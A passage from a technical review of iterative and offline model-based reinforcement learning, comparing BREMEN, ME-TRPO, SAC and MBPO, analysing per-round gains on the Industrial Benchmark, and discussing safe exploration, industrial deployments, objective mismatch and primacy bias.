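BRAC is nearly as good as BREMEN when trained on a million transitions, but with 100,000 the average BRAC policy is worse than the one that collected the data. In iterative training, that worse policy would collect the next batch. Offline methods that perform similarly on a large dataset can therefore perform very differently when each round learns from a small one.

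ME-TRPO is the most informative comparison because it shares BREMEN's ensemble and trust-region steps but lacks the reset. It lost more than half the original return even with a million transitions. The clone's scores show that the reset alone adds almost nothing. The gain comes from optimising in the model, and the reset seems to keep that optimisation where the model is usable.

The other ablations matter less. Larger ensembles generally did better, but ten networks did no better than five. Adding a fixed amount of noise to the actions worked better than letting the policy learn how much to add. Hopper needed three times as many policy steps per round as the other robots.

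The searches that found these settings also used deployments. Matsushima and colleagues tried three rollout lengths, five step sizes and three numbers of policy steps. Testing only the three numbers of policy steps on a robot, with five deployments per run, takes 15 deployments per seed. The count of five to ten deployments excludes this search, which a plant operator would have to do in a simulator or on a similar machine.

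### Online learning needs less data and far more deployments

Given the same number of transitions and no limit on deployments, SAC did substantially better than BREMEN, but it changed its data-collecting policy 100,000 to 500,000 times. If somebody had to spend one minute validating each new policy, the checks would take between 69 and 347 days. Checking BREMEN's policies would take ten minutes at most, although each of its rounds needs two to three hours of computing. The loop therefore uses extra data to reduce the number of deployments, which makes sense only where deployments are the main constraint.

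By contrast, BREMEN did better with five to ten deployed policies than online ME-TRPO did with 500, even though Matsushima and colleagues tuned ME-TRPO carefully. Refitting the model 50 to 100 times as often evidently didn't make up for ME-TRPO's lack of a reset. But the two algorithms differ in more than the number of rounds, so this doesn't show that fewer refits are better.

### Recent work and fine-tuning

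Much of the work on limited deployments since BREMEN has been theoretical. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) lists several extensions of the guarantees, including Zhang and colleagues' algorithm for exploring without a reward. Its own method optimises the schedule of updates. The method builds a graph in which each edge carries the estimated value of a deployment and the risk that the update is unsafe, then uses the graph to choose how many updates to make, when to make them and how much risk to accept in each. The SimPLe, BREMEN and MUSBO experiments fixed the number and size of the batches in advance, while PILCO and ME-TRPO keep running rounds until the policy performs well on the real system.

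*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys applications such as public health and describes a cycle in which the policy also learns *during* each deployment. Analysts then study the data offline and redesign the system for the next deployment. In such a system, a rise in return from one deployment to the next could come from the redesign or from the learning during deployment.

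The most common compromise between offline and online learning is offline-to-online fine-tuning, which trains a policy on a fixed dataset and then keeps updating it online. This reduces early exploration, but the return often drops when the online phase starts. One cause is the pessimism that made the offline phase safe. Suppose the policy's usual action earns 100, but a pessimistic learner estimates its value at 60. Early in fine-tuning, the learner tries another action that earns 80 and estimates its value correctly. It then switches to this worse action, and the return falls by 20 until new data corrects the estimate for the first one.

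In a loop with five deployments, the worse policy would run for a whole batch. BREMEN reduces this risk by starting each round from a clone of previously deployed behaviour, although optimisation can still make the policy worse than the clone.

Fine-tuning can also suffer when the starting policy explores too little. Kaiser and colleagues started PPO from SimPLe's policies and got a useful head start, but lower final scores. They attributed the lower scores to poor exploration, since SimPLe's policies had almost stopped varying their actions by the end of its 15 rounds.

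### The three tests applied

The overall rise from a random policy to a successful one is much larger than the noise, so ME-TRPO, BREMEN and MUSBO pass the first test for the loop as a whole. Gains from single rounds are harder to confirm. BREMEN's return on Hopper in the million-transition offline test had a standard deviation of 852 across five seeds. If two successive rounds were that noisy and varied independently, a gain of less than about 1,000 between them would be hard to detect.

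Kaiser and colleagues ran a version of the same-data comparison, varying the number of rounds while holding the total at 100,000 interactions, and concluded that 15 rounds were beneficial. Each round of SimPLe normally includes model and policy training, so more rounds also meant more computation unless they compensated for that. The benefit also depends on the task. They mention an earlier world-model system for a 3D shooter and a racing game that needed only one round, because random actions explored everything that mattered.

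Matsushima and colleagues published both halves of such a comparison without putting them together. Five deployments of 200,000 transitions, or ten of 100,000, make a million. An appendix gives the returns after a single offline round on a million transitions from a random policy:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 470 | −285 | 34 | 2 |
| BREMEN | 905 | 3,627 | 270 | 254 |
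| ME-TRPO | 2,221 | 2,701 | 321 | 262 |
| BCQ | 1,222 | 2,887 | 206 | 228 |
| BRAC | 1,057 | 3,449 | 227 | 29 |

Ant, Hopper and Walker2d earn about one point per step for staying upright, so standing still for a full episode of 1,000 steps would earn roughly 1,000. By that standard BREMEN's Ant had learned nothing useful, and its Hopper and Walker2d fell over early. Only HalfCheetah learned to run. BREMEN also had no clear advantage over the other methods here, and on Ant it did much worse than ME-TRPO, probably because staying close to a random policy hurts performance. Its success in the loop must therefore come largely from the later batches, which contain states that random actions rarely reach.

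The match isn't exact, because the single round used 6,250 policy steps while the loops used between 10,000 and 60,000 in total. A random starting policy also favours the loop, since almost any later policy will collect better data. The tests with partly trained policies suggest how much a larger batch from a competent controller could do instead. Going from 50,000 to a million transitions raised BREMEN's return on Ant from 1,347 to 3,328 and on HalfCheetah from 5,823 to 8,055, but made no clear difference on Hopper or Walker2d. A plant operator has to choose between a loop and one large batch from such a controller, but none of these studies compared the two.

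None of them reports a frozen-model comparison either. One would be easy to run with BREMEN by keeping the model networks from an early round while the cloning and policy steps continue. If the networks came from the first, random batch, the loop would probably fail on Hopper and Walker2d, where a million random transitions were not enough to learn to walk. The result of freezing them after the third or fourth round is harder to predict, and it would show whether the later refits are worth doing.

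## An industrial control benchmark: gains per round with and without diverse policies

In the BREMEN experiments, each deployment collected at least 100,000 transitions. A plant that logs one transition every five minutes would take 347 days to produce that many. Najib and colleagues collected 2,000 per round on their simulated machine. They published the cost after every round, so readers can calculate how much each round added.

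### The simulated machine

Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*, based the Industrial Benchmark on their experience with systems such as gas and wind turbines, but it doesn't imitate any particular machine. At each step, the controller can move the velocity by at most 1 point, the shift by 5.75 and the gain by 10, each on a scale from 0 to 100. It can't change the setpoint, which stands for something like the demanded load or the wind speed. The reward is

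$$r = -c - 3f$$

where $c$ is consumption and $f$ is fatigue. Higher velocity and gain use more energy but cause less fatigue, so the controller has to find a compromise. It also can't settle on one fixed set of values, because the best policy moves the shift back and forth in a regular rhythm.

Much of this behavior is hard to learn from a log. A change in velocity or gain takes five to nine steps to affect consumption. Fatigue depends partly on two hidden variables. Once either reaches 1.2, it usually keeps growing by 10% per step up to a cap, and fatigue jumps. The log records only six of the 20 numbers in the machine's full state. The fifteen past observations in the Siemens model cover the delay in consumption, but the hidden wear can build up over a longer period.

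With the setpoint and all three settings at 50, the published formulas give an operating cost of 70 per step and a fatigue penalty between 61 and 182. So the costs of about 200 that Najib and colleagues report are evidently averages per step.

Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the benchmark's reward flawed because it encourages inaction. They add a large penalty for any difference between the machine's output and the setpoint. In the original design, however, the velocity doesn't have to match the setpoint, just as a turbine doesn't have to match the wind speed. Because their reward is different, their scores aren't comparable with the Siemens costs.

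### A loss with three parts

The Siemens algorithm trains ten policies together in the learned model. Averaged over starting states, it minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{KH}\sum_{k,t} r_{k,t} \;+\; \frac{\alpha_s}{KH}\sum_{k,t}\max(0,\ \delta - \ell_{k,t}) \;-\; \alpha_d \min_{k \neq k'} D(T_k, T_{k'})$$

where $K = 10$ is the number of policies and $H = 100$ is the length of an imagined rollout.

The first term is the predicted reward, and the second is a safety penalty that depends on how usual an action is. For each state, a network learns the mean and spread of the actions in the data. The likelihood score $\ell$ is 1 if the policy chooses the mean action and approaches 0 as the action moves away from the mean. The penalty is zero as long as $\ell$ is at least the threshold $\delta$. If $\delta$ were 0.5, for example, all three adjustments could be 1.18 standard deviations from the mean without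 penalty, or one could be 2.04 standard deviations away if the other two were at the mean.

Najib and colleagues prefer this zone to the usual method of weighing reward against imitation of the old controller, which they consider counterintuitive for safety-critical systems. But the penalty can never exceed $\alpha_s\delta$ per step, so a large enough predicted reward can outweigh it. The penalty also depends on whether an action is familiar, regardless of whether it is harmful. If a round includes unusual, low-reward actions, the spread in the data grows and the next round's zone widens, so only the predicted reward keeps the policy away from those actions.

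The third term rewards diversity. $D$ is the average distance between the states that two policies reach at the same time step, and the loss counts only the closest pair. An average over all pairs would allow a single outlier to satisfy the term. If nine policies were identical and the tenth were at a distance of 10 from them, the average distance would be 2, but the smallest would be 0.

By default, the diversity term excludes the first policy, which optimises only reward and safety. Najib and colleagues score only this policy, but the other nine also run on the machine and supply data.

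### What each round added

In one experiment, the initial data came from five runs of 200 steps, with random actions that kept all the settings between 30 and 70. The learned policies could not leave that range, and this hard limit replaced the likelihood zone. The other experiment used the likelihood zone and started with data from the "medium" controller, which steers every setting towards 50 but takes random actions 33% of the time. In each round, all ten policies ran for 200 steps. The table gives the first policy's cost and the resulting gain, each with its standard error. The standard errors of the gains assume that successive rounds vary independently.

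| Starting data and cost | Round | Cost without diversity | Gain | Cost with diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 216.5 | 1 | 203.5 ± 2.6 | 13.0 ± 2.6 | 204.3 ± 2.4 | 12.2 ± 2.4 |
| | 2 | 194.0 ± 4.5 | 9.5 ± 5.2 | 190.6 ± 1.0 | 13.7 ± 2.6 |
| | 3 | 189.2 ± 2.0 | 4.8 ± 4.9 | 186.5 ± 1.5 | 4.1 ± 1.8 |
| | 4 | 188.9 ± 4.8 | 0.3 ± 5.2 | 182.7 ± 1.2 | 3.8 ± 1.9 |
| Medium, 234.0 | 1 | 199.8 ± 3.4 | 34.2 ± 3.4 | 198.7 ± 3.5 | 35.3 ± 3.5 |
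| | 2 | 197.4 ± 3.8 | 2.4 ± 5.1 | 197.0 ± 1.6 | 1.7 ± 3.8 |
| | 3 | 196.8 ± 15.2 | 0.6 ± 15.7 | 194.0 ± 1.4 | 3.0 ± 2.1 |

With random starting data and diverse policies, the gains accumulate. Rounds two to four together lower the cost by 21.6, about eight times the standard error. The second round's gain is convincing on its own, but the third and fourth gains are each only about twice their standard errors. Without diverse policies, the last three rounds together lower the cost by 14.6 ± 5.5, almost all of it by the third round.

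With the medium controller as the starting point, the first round provides about nine tenths of the total improvement, both with and without diversity. The later rounds add 4.7 ± 3.8 with diversity and 3.0 ± 15.6 without it, so there is no clear evidence that redeploying helped from this more realistic starting point.

The first-round gains are also hard to interpret because the baseline is the average cost of the starting data, which include random actions. Without the randomness, the medium controller might already have had an average cost much lower than 234.0, but Najib and colleagues don't report that figure.

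The larger later gains with random data may be due to how slowly random actions change the velocity. After 200 random steps of at most 1 point each, the velocity is typically only about 8 points from its starting point. A policy that pushes steadily in one direction crosses the permitted range in 40 steps, so the first deployed policies could supply data that the random runs lacked.

As in linear-quadratic control, the gains probably also shrink because each new batch is a smaller share of the data. The model had 1,000 transitions in the first round, then 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000. If the gap to the lowest achievable cost fell as one over the square root of the number of transitions, a second-round gain of 13.7 would be followed by gains of 4.2 and 2.2. The measured gains with diverse policies were 4.1 and 3.8. Najib and colleagues don't report the lowest achievable cost, although they could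 have estimated it by optimising a policy directly on the simulator.

### Better policies, or fewer bad runs?

The final cost with diversity is lower by 6.2 ± 4.9 for random data and 2.8 ± 15.3 for the medium controller. Neither difference is statistically clear. Both versions deployed ten policies and collected the same number of transitions, so the differences can't be due to the amount of data.

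There is better evidence that diversity made the loop more consistent. From the second round onwards, every standard error is smaller with diversity, and the contrast is greatest in the last round from the medium controller, at 1.4 with diversity and 15.2 without. If the 15.2 came from a single bad run and all the others had the same cost, that cost would be about 181.6, which is better than the diverse version's average of 194.0. In that case, diversity would have prevented a failure but made the successful runs worse. The averages alone can't show whether this happened.

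The number of runs is also uncertain, because the text gives three repetitions but the caption to the cost tables gives six. Either number is small for finding rare failures. If one loop in five failed, three repetitions would show no failures about half the time, and six would show none about a quarter of the time.

Gu and colleagues show why this matters on the same simulator. They trained each of three online methods 50 times, with 35,000 steps per run and no transition model. Runs of two of the methods, TD3 and DDPG, either solved the task or got stuck on a very bad policy. The policy from the best TD3 run moved the gain as low as possible and the shift as high as possible. Gu and colleagues fixed these two settings and let a conventional controller handle the velocity. This setup matched the best TD3 run without the risk of a failed training run. However, their task had a constant setpoint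 and used their own reward.

### When predicted and real costs agree

Najib and colleagues also compared the cost predicted during policy training with the real cost in deployment. With random starting data, the predictions were much closer to the real cost when the policies were diverse. They suggest that more varied trajectories improve the transition model and so reduce model bias. This is plausible, but the two versions trained different policies, which may also have visited states of different difficulty. Testing both models on the same held-out log would separate these effects. Even if predicted and real costs agree closely, the model may still underrate an option that was never tried, like the delivery robot's route B.

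With the medium controller, diversity made no significant difference to model bias. Najib and colleagues believe that the likelihood zone already encourages diversity, since varied data widen the zone and weaken the safety penalty in later rounds. But the data have to become varied before the zone can widen. The zone may instead have kept both versions close to familiar actions, where the model was already fairly accurate. Without the diversity term, the ten policies should spread out over the rounds if the first explanation is right and stay close together if the second is. The distances between the deployed trajectories could show which happened, but Najib and colleagues don't report them.

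### The cost of the other nine policies

The published costs cover one tenth of the steps run on the machine. The paper's aim is to explore without doing worse than the original controller, and the first policy achieves this on average in every round. The paper does not report costs for the other nine policies or how often they left the likelihood zone.

A plant owner pays the operating costs of all ten policies. Suppose that, in the experiment with random starting data, each of the nine exploring policies costs 10 more per step than it would without the diversity term. The three batches that feed rounds two to four contain 5,400 exploring steps, so the extra cost is 54,000. If the final policy's true advantage is 6.2 per step, the owner recovers this cost after about 8,700 steps, or 30 days at five minutes per step. If the advantage is only 1, recovering it takes more than six months.

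Najib and colleagues did not run a frozen-model comparison or a same-data comparison. The same-data comparison would have been easy to run by having the random controller collect 7,000 transitions and training one policy on them. An earlier Siemens study, *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), used offline batches of 100,000 samples from this simulator, far more than the whole loop collected.

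### Safer and more selective ways to collect data

*Guided Safe Shooting* reports how often the system is in an unsafe state. The method refits the model after every 200-step episode and plans each action by simulating many candidates. The planners choose the candidate with the fewest predicted unsafe steps and use the reward to break ties. In a version of Acrobot, the reward rises with the height of the pendulum's tip, but anything above a certain height is unsafe.

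Three planners that ignored the limit spent about 9–12% of their time in the unsafe region during the first 15% of episodes, and about 25% over all episodes. For the planners that respected the limit, the share fell, for example from 2.5% to 1.1%. The confidence intervals are wide, but the pattern is plausible because a better model helps planners reach the forbidden height if they ignore the limit and stay below it if they respect it. Rising return is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the reward accounts for the harm.

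Two of the safe planners also use diversity, but only inside the model. They search a varied collection of small neural-network policies and carry out one action from the best policy. This worked better than random action sequences on Acrobot and slightly worse on a simpler pendulum. The other candidates never run on the real system, so searching them takes only computing time but yields no real data about them. A wrong model prediction can still lead the system into an unsafe state.

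Other methods explore more selectively than the Siemens loop, in which nine policies explore in every round. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explores only when the policy with the best predicted return would not provide enough information. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) starts with a cautious policy and tries new actions only when there is enough safety margin. In 30 simulated runs, two baselines broke the safety constraint every time and this method never did. Increasing the number of deployments from one to two and then five let it try more new actions, because each deployment could be a small step.

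In *Active Learning for Iterative Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Tedesco and colleagues (2023) direct exploration towards state-action pairs that are rare in the dataset and train more on high-return trajectories. On Atari, their policies' average return rose steadily from 65.4 to 140.2. This shows that repeated offline learning can keep improving a policy, but not how much of the gain came from the choice of data.

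Theory also supports choosing data carefully. *Sample Efficient Active Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Kushwaha and Dukkipati, 2026) proves that a learner can get within $\epsilon$ of the best policy using on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ actively chosen transitions. The paper compares this with purely offline learning, which needs at least on the order of $1/(\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the extra factor is 10,000. However, this comparison ignores constants, and the analysis models uncertainty with Gaussian processes, not neural networks.

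### Cooling plants, turbines and a fusion reactor

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest industrial parallel to the loop, a controller for the cooling systems of two large commercial sites. The controller used an ensemble of networks instead of a transition model to predict how much energy the system would use after an action and whether the action would break any of 24 operating constraints. Engineers retrained the networks every day on the data collected so far. The controller rejected actions that it predicted would break a constraint, and sometimes explored actions with uncertain outcomes.

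In three-month trials, the learned controller alternated daily with the existing one, and the analysis compared hours with similar weather and building load. The learned controller saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other. Cumulative savings rose over time at one of the sites. This is consistent with gains accumulating, but the developers list three possible reasons for the rise: more data, software fixes during the trial, and autumn weather that left more room for savings. They ran no ablations because each one would have required running two policies side by side for too long.

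The trial shows why an old controller's log can be a poor substitute for new data. The existing controller followed fixed rules, so many of its actions rarely varied. Networks trained on its log often predicted well without using the action at all. The developers therefore preferred to train on data from the learned controller, even though it supplied only about 300 samples a day. At such a plant, a single larger batch from the old controller would probably have added little.

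Many other industrial uses learn from one batch. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al., 2025) reports energy savings of 14–21% over 2,000 hours in a working data centre, with no safety violations. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a gas-turbine tuner from Siemens Energy and the Dubai utility DEWA that combines reinforcement learning with a simulated copy of the turbine and runs on four turbines. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) includes a distillation column controller that learned first from historical data and then online. These cases show that a first deployment can be worthwhile, but they don't measure the value of a second or third batch.

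A fusion experiment at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego shows another way to improve between deployments. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) fitted 25 transition models to about 18,000 past experiments, trained a policy in those models and ran it on the tokamak. The policy had learned from smooth measurements reconstructed after each experiment, but on the tokamak it received noisier real-time estimates.

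In a November 2026 follow-up, *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues trained a network to turn the smooth measurements into realistic noisy ones for the new policy to practise with. They also gave the policy a summary of the plasma's recent history. The training data were again about 16,000 historical experiments, and any runs controlled by the first policy would be a tiny share of them. If the second policy performs better on the machine, it is probably because of the engineers' redesign rather than the data the first policy collected.

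## Whether a more accurate model produces a better policy

The tokamak engineers changed too many things between deployments to isolate the effect of new data on their models. Even if new data make a model more accurate, the next policy may not improve. Researchers can test this directly in simulators by changing the model, measuring its error and running the same planner or learner on each version.

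### One planner, many models

Kégl and colleagues used the same planner for every Acrobot experiment and changed only the type of transition model. Each loop ran for 100 rounds of 200 steps and refitted the model every round on all the data so far. The final score is the mean reward over the last 50 rounds, on the scale where 0 is random actions and 1 is the same planner with the true dynamics.

They recorded the pendulum's angles in two ways. In the "raw angles" version, each angle is a number between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, so the number jumps from one end of that range to the other when the upper link passes through upright, although the link has hardly moved. The other version uses the sines and cosines of the angles, which change smoothly.

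The jump is hard to predict because when the pendulum almost stops near the top, the next angle may be close to $\pi$ or close to $-\pi$. A model that predicts the average of the two gives an angle near 0, where the pendulum hangs straight down. A single Gaussian (a bell curve) has to spread over everything in between, while a mixture of ten Gaussians can put a narrow peak at each end.

The table compares five models on raw angles. Accuracy is the share of variance each model explains on a fixed test log, where 1 is perfect. The log came from a planner that used a linear model after one round.

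| Model | One-step accuracy | Ten-step accuracy | Final score in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Neural network, fixed spread | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Neural networks, one Gaussian | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Neural network, ten Gaussians | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Ten Gaussians, one variable at a time | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

Two of the models have the same one-step accuracy, but their loops end with scores of 0.61 and 0.96. Across these five models, the final score correlates more strongly with ten-step accuracy (0.79) than with one-step accuracy (0.42), although five models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. The single-Gaussian model is an exception, since it predicts worse than the fixed-spread network over both one and ten steps but still produces better behaviour. Most models predicted well on a log of random actions, so accuracy on that log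 was a poor guide to how well the loop would do.

More rounds did not always make up for a poorly suited model. The best mixture reached 70% of the optimum after about eight rounds, the fixed-spread network needed about 70 rounds, and the linear model never reached that level. Ross and Bagnell's theory allows for such a limit on performance when no model in the class fits the data. The score also depended on how the planner used the model. When the planner used only the best mixture's average prediction, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.71.

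With sines and cosines, most of the neural networks scored above 0.94, and using only the average prediction did no harm. PETS, which plans with an ensemble of networks, scored 0.99 and reached 70% of the optimum in about five rounds. It needed between a quarter and half of the data an earlier implementation used. Kégl and colleagues attribute this to shorter rounds and more frequent refits.

### Training for longer predictions

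If ten-step accuracy matters more, engineers could train for it. *Multi-timestep models for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* replaces the usual one-step loss with a weighted sum over several steps:

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{h} \alpha_j\, \ell(s_{t+j}, \hat s_{t+j})$$

Here $\hat s_{t+j}$ is the prediction after the model has run $j$ times on its own output, using the logged actions, and $\ell$ is the prediction loss. Because errors compound, the later terms are larger and would dominate if all terms were weighted equally. Weights that shrink exponentially with $j$ worked best, and they greatly improved predictions many steps ahead on the cart-and-pole task, especially when the measurements were noisy.

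The effect on policies was much weaker, even with a single batch. On data from a half-trained policy, ten-step training raised the average return from 813 to 842, but the 90% confidence intervals (±20 and ±36) overlap, and there were only three seeds. On data from random actions, the one-step model did better, with a return of 309 compared with 179 to 215 for the multi-step models. In the iterated loop, the differences were not significant.

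The paper does not establish the cause. The benefit may be too small to detect, since the one-batch gain was under 4% and three repetitions of a noisy loop could easily hide that. The follow-up paper, *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (2024), supports this explanation because, without noise, the new loss only slightly improved the return of a strong one-step model.

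If the first batches resemble the random data, multi-step training could also slow the loop in early rounds and help only once the policy has improved, so the early loss may cancel the later benefit. Or the loop may correct the one-step model anyway, because deployment reveals the long-range errors that the policy exploited. Testing both models on each round's batch, preferably with many more than three seeds, would help to separate these explanations.

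### Accuracy in the wrong places

A model can also improve in parts of the system that the policy doesn't use. The standard training loss counts every logged transition equally, while the return may depend on a few critical moments. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and tested how closely reward correlates with model likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the recorded outcomes.

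"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" used PETS to train 1,000 models of a cart and pole and 2,400 of HalfCheetah, then measured the likelihood each model assigned to three kinds of dataset. On expert data, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward. This relationship weakened as the datasets covered more of the state space, and there was no clear trend on data that covered all of it. The relationship was somewhat stronger when the models were tested on continuous trajectories instead of shuffled transitions.

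In another experiment, they deliberately damaged a good cart-and-pole model. Planning with the original model earned a reward of 176, out of a maximum of about 180. They adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that lowered the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. Along an expert trajectory, the planned actions looked much the same except at one moment. Ordinary training doesn't search for such a model, but its loss doesn't rule one out.

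The mismatch also means that a falling prediction error is not evidence that gains are accumulating across rounds. On the cart and pole, the reward reached its maximum well before the model's loss stopped falling, so later batches improved the model but could not raise the reward further. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites other work in which extra accuracy adds less and less to performance.

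Irrelevant data can slow learning. Lambert and colleagues began some runs with 200 random transitions and others with up to 20,000, all from a small region around the starting position. Runs with more of this data learned more slowly. Data aggregation keeps such transitions in every later fit, so a large first batch from a controller that visits few states may continue to slow learning in later rounds.

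### Weighting the data towards the policy

One possible fix is to give more weight to the transitions that matter. Lambert and colleagues reduced the weight of each transition exponentially with its distance from an expert's path. This improved the reward with small datasets, but results became more variable with large ones. Restricting the data to points very near the path also hurt performance, because the model was then unreliable whenever the planner left the path. The method needs the expert's path in advance, but finding such a path is usually the purpose of the loop.

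A loop can use the latest policy's behaviour as a substitute for the next policy's. PDML, for example, gives more weight to transitions that resemble those of the current policy. However, the model is then used to train a different policy, so these weights can still give too little weight to the states that matter for training it.

Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, derive the weights from the decision problem itself. They score a candidate model $P$ by

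$$L(w,V,P) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,w(s,a)\left(\mathbb{E}_{\tilde s \sim P}[V(\tilde s)] - V(s')\right)\right]$$

where the outer average runs over the log and $s'$ is the state that really followed. The weight $w$ compares how often the new policy and the log visit a state-action pair, as Ross and Bagnell's coverage ratio does. $V$ is the long-run value of a state, so confusing two next states costs nothing if they are equally valuable.

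Neither $w$ nor $V$ is known exactly, so the method considers a set of possible weights and value functions and picks the model whose worst score over the set is closest to zero. If the set contains the right functions, the model's error in predicting a policy's return is at most $\gamma$ times that worst score. A policy optimised in the model then falls short of the best policy by at most $2\gamma$ times that score.

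The weighting can't supply data that the log lacks. Voloshin and colleagues note that with online data collection the weight is 1 everywhere, because the policy being evaluated also generates the data. Deploying the policy therefore achieves with real data what the weighting tries to achieve by calculation. The weighting could still help between deployments if an operator can make only a few, but the method was designed for a single batch.

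According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a model that overfits the current policy's data is often acceptable for a single task but becomes a serious problem when the environment changes. If a machine wears, for instance, model errors that were harmless for several rounds could become harmful.

### When imagined data make the policy worse

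Janner and colleagues' method, MBPO, adds transitions generated by a learned model to SAC's training data. Removing them leaves plain SAC, so comparing the two shows what the model contributes. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) compares them on two sets of simulated robot tasks that use the same physics engine. MBPO did better than SAC on all six OpenAI Gym tasks. On six of the 15 DeepMind Control Suite tasks tested, MBPO never improved on a random policy, whereas SAC learned all six.

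By default, imagined data made up 95% of each training batch. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, even a small share severely reduced performance. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried 174 combinations of settings in 441 runs. Some reduced the model's error, but none gave consistently better policies. ALM, a second algorithm that trains its policy on imagined data, failed in the same way.

One experiment replaced the learned model with the simulator itself to separate the effect of model error from that of the policy learner. With perfect one-step predictions, the policy improved on tasks where it had learned nothing with the learned model. But it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC on four of the six tasks. Model error explains the complete failures, but the remaining shortfall must come from how the policy learner uses the data.

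MBPO refits its model every 250 steps, or 2,000 times in a run of 500,000 steps. The policy still failed, because the new data never corrected the underlying fault. DreamerV3 also learns from imagined rollouts, but it performs very well on the DeepMind tasks.

### Two faults in what the model predicts

A year later, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced most of the failures to two ordinary design choices. They gradually fed MBPO's model the log of a successful SAC run on the humanoid task, so the model received good data however badly MBPO's own policy would have behaved.

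The model still predicted rewards near zero when the recorded rewards were much higher. A single network predicts the reward and the change in every state variable, and these quantities have very different scales, so errors in the reward had too little influence on the training loss. Since the model generated nearly all the policy learner's data, the policy learner learned that almost no action led to reward. Rescaling the prediction targets to similar ranges corrected the predicted rewards.

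The second fault was that the model predicted the change in state instead of the next state. Predicting the change is standard because most variables change slowly, but on the humanoid task it made the model's predictions far more uncertain. Predicting the next state reduced the uncertainty.

Both changes were necessary. Rescaling alone gave modest improvements, and direct prediction alone left returns close to random. Together they let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven follow-up tasks where it had previously failed, while keeping its good results in Gym. They also made two other methods work, M2AC and MACURA, which had failed on the humanoid task even though they discard uncertain imagined data. Filtering the imagined data can't correct an error built into the model that generates all of it.

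Predicting the next state directly isn't always better than predicting the change in state. *Multi-timestep models for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* uses models that predict the change in its policy experiments, based on earlier results. Engineers can compare both choices on their own log before deploying anything. A plot of predicted against recorded rewards would expose the scaling fault, which arises only when the loop learns the reward function, as the Siemens loop does.

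The two tasks that still failed involve a one-legged hopper. Its observations include a contact sensor whose reading jumps when the foot touches the ground, and MBPO's single Gaussian represents such jumps badly, much as in Acrobot with raw angles. Without the sensor, the repaired MBPO matched SAC at standing but not at hopping. In the earlier test, MBPO had done worse than SAC on the hopper even with a perfect model, so the policy learner is probably part of the problem.

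### Networks that cling to early data

A neural network that has trained heavily on early data may learn less from later data, an effect called primacy bias. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) countered it by periodically resetting the learner's networks while keeping all the collected data. On some tasks, the learner quickly recovered and then surpassed its earlier performance. A related effect, loss of plasticity, is a decline in a network's ability to learn after long training.

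Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, asked whether the bias is in the transition model or in the policy learner. They varied the amount of training for each separately, using MBPO on Hopper. Training the model twice as much made little difference, but training it five or ten times as much clearly lowered the return. The policy learner benefited from more training, up to 40 updates per real step, and got worse only at 80. Resetting the policy learner's networks reduced the return.

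They argue that the policy learner is less likely to overfit because it trains on a large and varied supply of imagined data, while the model has only the much smaller real dataset. To check whether poor data had caused the poor models, they used the policy from a run with too much model training to collect the initial data for a new run. The new run learned faster and had lower model error, so the policy's data were good enough to learn from.

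Resetting part of the model mainly repairs the damage from too much training. Qiao and colleagues trained the model ten times as much as usual and reset the last two of its four hidden layers every 20,000 steps. Returns improved on three of four robots, and late in training the model predicted the collected data better. The benefit was smaller with larger ensembles or less model training. For DreamerV2, a world-model algorithm, they tried different amounts of model training and compared the best results with and without resets. The average score on 20 DeepMind tasks rose only from 765 to 786 with resets, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

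Barkley and Fridovich-Keil had found nearly the opposite in their 2024 experiments. Resetting the model changed nothing, while resetting the policy learner let MBPO overtake ordinary SAC on two four-legged robot tasks. SAC with the same resets outperformed the reset MBPO on most tasks. The two studies are compatible because the DeepMind experiments trained the model at the normal rate, where primacy bias is weak, and a reset network still had to learn from the same badly scaled targets.

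### Old weights or a fresh start

At each refit, engineers can continue training the existing network (a warm start) or train a new one from scratch. The choice affects how much influence each batch has. Suppose five rounds collect equal batches, and each refit draws the same number of training examples at random from all the data collected so far. With warm starts, the first batch supplies about 46% of all the examples the network has trained on, and the fifth supplies 4%. If the network is instead trained from scratch after round five, each batch supplies 20%.

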